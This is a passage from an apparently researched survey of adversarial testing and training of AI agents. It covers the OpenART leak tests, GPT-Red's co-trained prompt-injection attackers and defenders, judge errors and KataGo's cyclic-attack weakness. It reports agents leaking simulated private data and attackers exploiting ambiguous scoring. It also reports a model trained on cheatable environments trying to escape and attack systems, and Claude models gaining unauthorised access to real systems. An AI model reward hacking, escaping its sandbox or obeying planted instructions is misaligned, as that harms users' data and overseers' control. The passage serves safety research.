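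The timing of the leaks supports testing whole tasks. In 10,000 runs, the agent took a median of 37 actions between first using altered material and first producing an unsafe output. It typically encountered the altered material 23% of the way through the run and leaked at 64%. In some cases it had recognised the risk early but didn't check again after the environment changed. OpenART's workflows have a median of 97 tool calls, while the medians for six earlier benchmarks ranged from 1 to 15.

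### GPT-Red: training the attacker and the defenders together

OpenART's agents do not learn from the attacks. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) trains a model to look for failures alongside models that learn to resist it. Most of the work concerns prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in material such as a web page or an email as though they came from its user.

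The researchers made most of the environments from ordinary capability tasks, such as searching the web or writing code. In a typical game, the defender starts the task, and the training program pauses it when the defender is about to read outside material. The attacker may edit only that material. Its goal might be to get the defender to send simulated private data to an outsider, and it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. The program then checks that the submission follows the rules and lets the defender continue.

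| Result | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker reaches its goal | Rewarded | Not rewarded for resisting |
| The defender resists and completes its task | Not rewarded | Rewarded |
| The defender resists but doesn't complete its task | Not rewarded | Not rewarded for the task |

A submission that breaks the rules earns the attacker no reward. The defender has to resist the attack and still complete its original task, because otherwise it could learn to refuse everything. Unlike a return-minimising adversary, the attacker gains nothing by making the task impossible.

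The attacker often settled on a narrow set of attacks when it faced a single defender, much as PAIRED's adversary settled on a narrow set of mazes. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. They also tried training only the attacker, which made it good at beating the defender it trained against but worse against others.

### How much more robust GPT-5.6 became

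GPT-5.6 was not one of the defenders in this game. OpenAI trained it afterwards, partly on attacks that GPT-Red generated, and the measured robustness depends heavily on the test:

- According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter public account, GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which are those placed in a message to the model.
- In scenarios from a public competition, which *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attempts succeeded. None of the attacks written by people did, after a correction for one grading error.
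- On strong attacks and kinds of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks.

On one class of direct attack, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. But the two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of GPT-Red. A controlled experiment with a smaller defender is better evidence for the method. In that experiment, training against an attacker that was also learning improved robustness faster, and to a higher level, than training against fixed attackers. OpenAI says GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, which matters because a model that does less is easier to protect.

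In the competition scenarios, GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for attacks by people. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

### When the judge or the scoring code is wrong

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses code to detect violations that can be verified directly, such as a protected string reaching a public folder. It uses a language-model judge for violations that need interpretation, such as deceptive messages, because these are hard to detect with code.

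In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), such judges misclassified 9–24% of runs by agents operating phones. Those judges decided whether the agent had completed its task, so the error rate for safety verdicts could be higher or lower. Testers can measure it by having people label the same runs, as *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) did for 250 tasks.

OpenART requires the code and the judge to agree, which reduces false alarms but makes missed failures more likely. If each independently recognised 90% of real leaks, both would recognise only 81%. The judge, GLM-5.2, also judged the runs in which it was the model under test. The human audit doesn't show how accurate the judge was, because the 99.3% refers to the checking code.

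Scoring errors occur in training too. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers often exploited ambiguous cases in which the scoring code recorded a violation even though the request was reasonable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports problems in over 10% of the company's production training environments, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. To study the effects of such faults, the company trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems.

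### Whether one agent's failures occur in another

Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine fixed models and found that attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the other eight. The researchers see this as a good sign for training because it means the attacker had learned to target each model's particular weaknesses. It also means that a tester's results for one model may not apply to another.

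In the public competition, how well attacks transferred to other models depended on which model they had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, a much more vulnerable model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. A tester who only replays attacks collected from weak models could therefore wrongly conclude that a stronger one is safe, a risk shared with replaying a humanoid agent's old falls.

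How well an attack transfers may also depend on who developed the target model. In one area tested on *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), attacks tuned on GPT-5.1 transferred better to other GPT models and to Gemini than to Claude.

A program that writes new attacks for each target may transfer better than the attacks it writes. The attacker in *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained against one model and then succeeded against six others without further training. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of the AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then achieved all three of its goals against the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50.

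That simulation closely matched the real system, but some tests do not. *GreyZone* (2026) warns that findings may not carry over to deployed applications if a benchmark simplifies the applications' permission checks and workflows. In a real company, a permission check might stop a leak that succeeds in OpenART, or a more complicated workflow might cause one that OpenART doesn't include.

### Agents that recognise a test, or think they do

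An agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use, so the tester would overestimate its safety. It may also take more risks if it believes its actions have no real consequences. OpenART's planner tries to make each workspace look as though people have been using it, but realistic files don't guarantee that an agent will believe the situation is real.

Anthropic describes the opposite mistake, in which models may have taken a real situation for a test. During security evaluations, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems because an outside company's test environment had been left connected to the internet. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that they may have explained away signs that the systems were real, though it hasn't established how much they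 understood. It now advises testers to tell a model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access.

These environments also need to be isolated. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor to detect escape attempts. It recommends running security tests by default in a sealed environment without internet access.

In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added a security exercise that has no solution within the rules, to see what a model does when it can't succeed legitimately. An impossible level can therefore be useful in a safety test, even though a teacher would avoid it. Anthropic found that training environments a model can't solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour.

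## What the cases share and where they differ

Which level a generator should propose depends on what the developer wants from it, and a small example shows how far the choices diverge.

### One agent and five levels

Suppose an agent meets five levels in deployment, and each episode returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The first three columns of numbers are assumptions, and the others are calculated from them.

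| Level | Success rate now | Best possible success rate | Share of deployment | Learnability | Regret | Failures here, as a share of all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 0.5 | 1 | 2% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0% |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | 7% | 0.09 | 0.9 | 6.3% |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0.9% |

SFL, the teacher that ranks levels by learnability, would choose B. A search for the most likely failure, as in the ACAS X tests, would choose C. A teacher with exact regret, as in some of the cheese mazes, would choose D. A return-minimising adversary would rank D and E equally, because the agent gets 0 on both, even though only D can be solved.

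Practical teachers may choose differently from ideal ones. MaxMC, which estimates regret from the agent's own best result, would choose C, because the agent has never shown that D is solvable. ALP-GMM couldn't choose from this table, because it needs earlier results for comparison.

The last column adds up to 8.3%, the agent's overall failure rate. None of the preferred levels has a failure rate close to this. The agent fails 50% of the time on B, 90% on C and 100% on D, and the plain average over the five levels is 68%. A tester needs each level's share of deployment to calculate the overall rate from these numbers. The sampling rule from the humanoid study would run about 16% of its tests on B, 73% on C, 1% on D and 10% on E. About 85% of those episodes would fail, but applying the weights would bring the estimate back to 8.3%.

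The choice of level also affects how much training lowers the failure rate. Mastering B alone would lower it to 7.3%, C alone to 2.0%, and D alone only to 8.2%. A developer who trusts the deployment shares should therefore work on C. But if D grew from 0.1% of deployment to 10%, and A shrank by the same amount, the failure rate would rise to 18.2%, and an agent that had mastered D would avoid more than half of those failures.

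However, D may be a poor place to start, because an agent that always fails has no better attempts to learn from. This is the argument for training on B, even though few of the agent's failures happen there.

### Training, failure search and risk estimation

| | Training an agent | Finding failures | Estimating the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Keeps learning | Stays fixed | Stays fixed |
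| Unsolvable levels | Waste practice | Worth finding only if the tester wants to see how the agent behaves there | Count if they occur in use |
| Likelihood of a level | Usually ignored | Can rank the failures | Essential |
| Variety | Enough to prevent forgetting and narrow skills | Enough to expose separate faults | Every region that contains failures |
| End of the search | When the training budget runs out | At the first failure, or when the budget runs out | When the estimate is precise enough |

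Five of the nine cases belong in the first column: the walkers, PAIRED, level replay and editing, the environments written by language models, and the cheese mazes. The ACAS X tests looked for failures, and the failure predictor both found falls and estimated how often they happen. The traffic generators and the safety tests for language-model agents cover both training and testing.

Testers disagree most about unsolvable levels. OpenART's planner lays out a safe workflow for every scenario, so a leak is always avoidable. The ACAS X search didn't filter out unsolvable scenarios, and many of the near-collisions it found depended on extreme flying. Filtering makes sense if the aim is to repair the agent, but the failure rate should still include unavoidable failures, because passengers are in danger whether or not a better system could have saved them. In the example, E accounts for 0.9 of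 the 8.3 percentage points, and no training can remove that 0.9.

How useful likelihood is depends on who or what produces the situations. Past frequencies are a reasonable guide for weather and ordinary traffic, which occur regardless of an agent's weaknesses. An attacker, however, looks for those weaknesses. If someone discovers that the agent always fails on D and can send it there at will, D's share of deployment is no longer 0.1%. A search that simulates a deliberate attacker, like OpenART's, can therefore ignore likelihood.

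Variety matters for every purpose, but many generators lose it as they run. PAIRED's adversary converged on a few maze designs, GPT-Red's attacker on a few attacks, and INDAGO's genetic algorithm on one kind of driving failure. A tester who only needs to prove that an agent can fail may stop after finding one failure, but someone who wants to repair the agent has to know how many separate faults remain.

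### Curriculum levels as tests

A curriculum produces hard levels, and any level that an agent has solved is known to be solvable. These levels can be a good test for a different agent, as terrain modelled on POET's was for ACCEL's walkers.

An agent's own curriculum is a weaker test. SFL would leave out D, PLR's buffer held mostly levels the agent had already mastered, and one humanoid agent still fell from new poses after it had mastered the old ones.

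Old training levels are therefore most useful for checking that an update hasn't brought back a failure the developers thought they had fixed. They are of little use for finding new failures.

### Failure finders as teachers

An agent can learn from a failure finder if it can avoid the failures and if what it learns applies in other situations. For instance, training against CAT's dangerous traffic also reduced collisions in ordinary traffic.

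*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) applies the idea to cooperation. An adversary chooses an agent's practice partners only from valid cooperative partners, and concentrates on the agent's weak points. The agent needed less practice than agents trained with partners drawn at random from a simulated population. The automatic tests used a program in place of a human player.

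*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows why the restriction to valid partners matters. In a coin-collecting game, an unrestricted adversary reduced every agent's score to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about the agents. Two adversaries that can't profit from such sabotage, one of them based on PAIRED, found real weaknesses in fixed agents. Training with adversaries of this kind also produced agents that scored well against both attacks. Although the game is small, this is good evidence that one objective can be used for both testing and training agents.

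Too much adversarial practice can damage ordinary performance. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained controllers for a simulated wind farm in an arms race against adversaries that falsified the sensor readings. The controller from the sixth round could no longer handle ordinary sensor noise, and the one from the ninth could no longer operate with accurate readings. A teacher built from a failure finder therefore has to mix in normal levels such as A, though a tester can ignore them.

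### Opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to surround territory. A player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. Either player may pass, and the game ends when both do. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learns by playing against itself. It chooses moves by tree search, and researchers measure the amount of search in "visits" per move.

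Self-play resembles an ideal curriculum, since the opponent is always as strong as the student. Idealised versions provably lead to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested how far this holds in practice by training a new network, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict its replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

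Wang and colleagues used a curriculum to train an adversary to find failures in KataGo's play. A network that starts from random weights loses almost every game against KataGo, so the adversary first played an early version that used no search. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, it moved on to a stronger version or one that searched more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, although it was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule that prevents KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

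A second adversary, trained against this modified program, lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

This "cyclic" attack beat the unmodified KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits, where Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, which can take KataGo over an hour per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. Samvelyan contrasts this computationally intensive approach with MADRID, his method of searching for football situations, which doesn't require training an attacker.

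The adversary plays Go badly, and amateurs beat it. But a Go expert on the research team learned the cyclic attack from its games and used it to win more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start and said he wasn't confident he could do so consistently. The comparison isn't controlled, because the KataGo versions differed, but it shows how much stronger the program is in ordinary play than against this one attack.

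The ring positions resemble level D. KataGo usually fails in them, a human can handle them, and they are rare in self-play. A search that favours likely situations would have ranked them low, but an opponent who knows the attack can try to create one in every game.

### Attempts to train the weakness away

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games in the middle of a cyclic attack. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different cyclic attack.

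Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo with this defence and tried two others. For the first, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the improved KataGo. Adversarial games made up 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play, to preserve its general skill. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, because the convolutional design was a suspected cause of the weakness. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

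| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move by the defended program | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
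| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences worked against attacks KataGo had already faced. After nine rounds of training, it lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the earlier attackers in the series when it had enough search. The separately trained attacker still beat it 81% of the time at 512 visits, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the defended program. More search almost eliminated that attack, so the training gave some protection, but it didn't stop the ninth attacker.

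Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, with differences that hardly matter to a human player. Even after practice against many such rings, KataGo had not learned a general way to recognise the danger. The gift attack exploits a different weakness. KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position.

Tseng and colleagues suggest training against far more attacks, or making the program generalise better from the ones it encounters. The first would take a lot of computation with their method, because the attackers in the nine-round series needed 18 times as much as the defences. They also mention training with populations of opponents, and methods that keep self-play from cycling between strategies.

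Later work on other games gives mixed support for these ideas. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a freshly trained opponent beat agents from a league, a population of competing agents, about 94% of the time. In a small coin game, *GARIP* (2026) restrained self-play by keeping the policy close to a running average of its earlier versions. A freshly trained opponent averaged about −11 points against the resulting agent, compared with about +8 against a method with a fixed reference policy. But a passive agent can look robust by this measure, and the game is much simpler than Go.

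KataGo's training site announced in August 2026 that self-play was switching to transformer networks, which are stronger and more efficient than the older ones. No one appears to have published a test of the cyclic attack on these networks. The transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained was vulnerable, so the new design alone is probably not a fix.

### Sharing a generator and keeping a separate test

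The strongest argument for merging training and testing is that a failure remains dangerous until it is fixed, and the program that found it can usually generate similar cases for the agent to practice on. An adaptive generator can also keep up as the agent improves, which helped Wallace and colleagues train more robust defenders. Training and testing also share much of their engineering, including simulators and checks that a level is solvable.

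The strongest argument for separation is that training on a test makes it unreliable. KataGo would have seemed nearly safe from its record against the earlier attackers in the nine-round series, but it was still vulnerable to a new attacker. Holding out some of the earlier attackers' games or prompts from training would not have revealed this weakness, because the new attacker used a variation that the earlier ones had not produced.

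A shared loop can also make a defence look strong when the attacker is weak. The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers in the series had relatively low win rates against the versions of KataGo they trained on. But the ninth attacker beat all of those versions, even when KataGo used a lot of search. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training, and that those versions of KataGo were no more robust than the final one.

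These results support using the same search methods for training and testing, but reserving a separate attacker for the final test. The tester should train this attacker separately, preferably from a different starting point, and the developer should not train on its attacks before the test. If the developer trains on them afterward, the next test needs a new attacker. This takes a lot of compute if attacks require as much as they did in Go, and a failed attack shows only that this particular attacker found no weakness.

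Safety work can also make an agent more capable. SENTINEL searches for an agent's mistakes, and training on them made the agent better at its task. A developer may then deploy the agent sooner or give it more freedom, perhaps before anyone has checked its goals. This concern is weak for ACAS X, because the system's whole purpose is to avoid collisions. It is stronger for general-purpose agents, which may have learned a wrong goal, as the mouse did in the cheese mazes.

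Keeping the test separate doesn't settle this, because the developer can train on any failure the tester reports. It matters more which failures the developer trains on. Training an agent to resist planted instructions, as in GPT-Red, is aimed more narrowly at safety than training it to finish more tasks. However, a more resistant agent is also easier to sell and to trust with sensitive work. None of the nine cases measured how much such improvements speed up deployment, so the size of this drawback is unknown.
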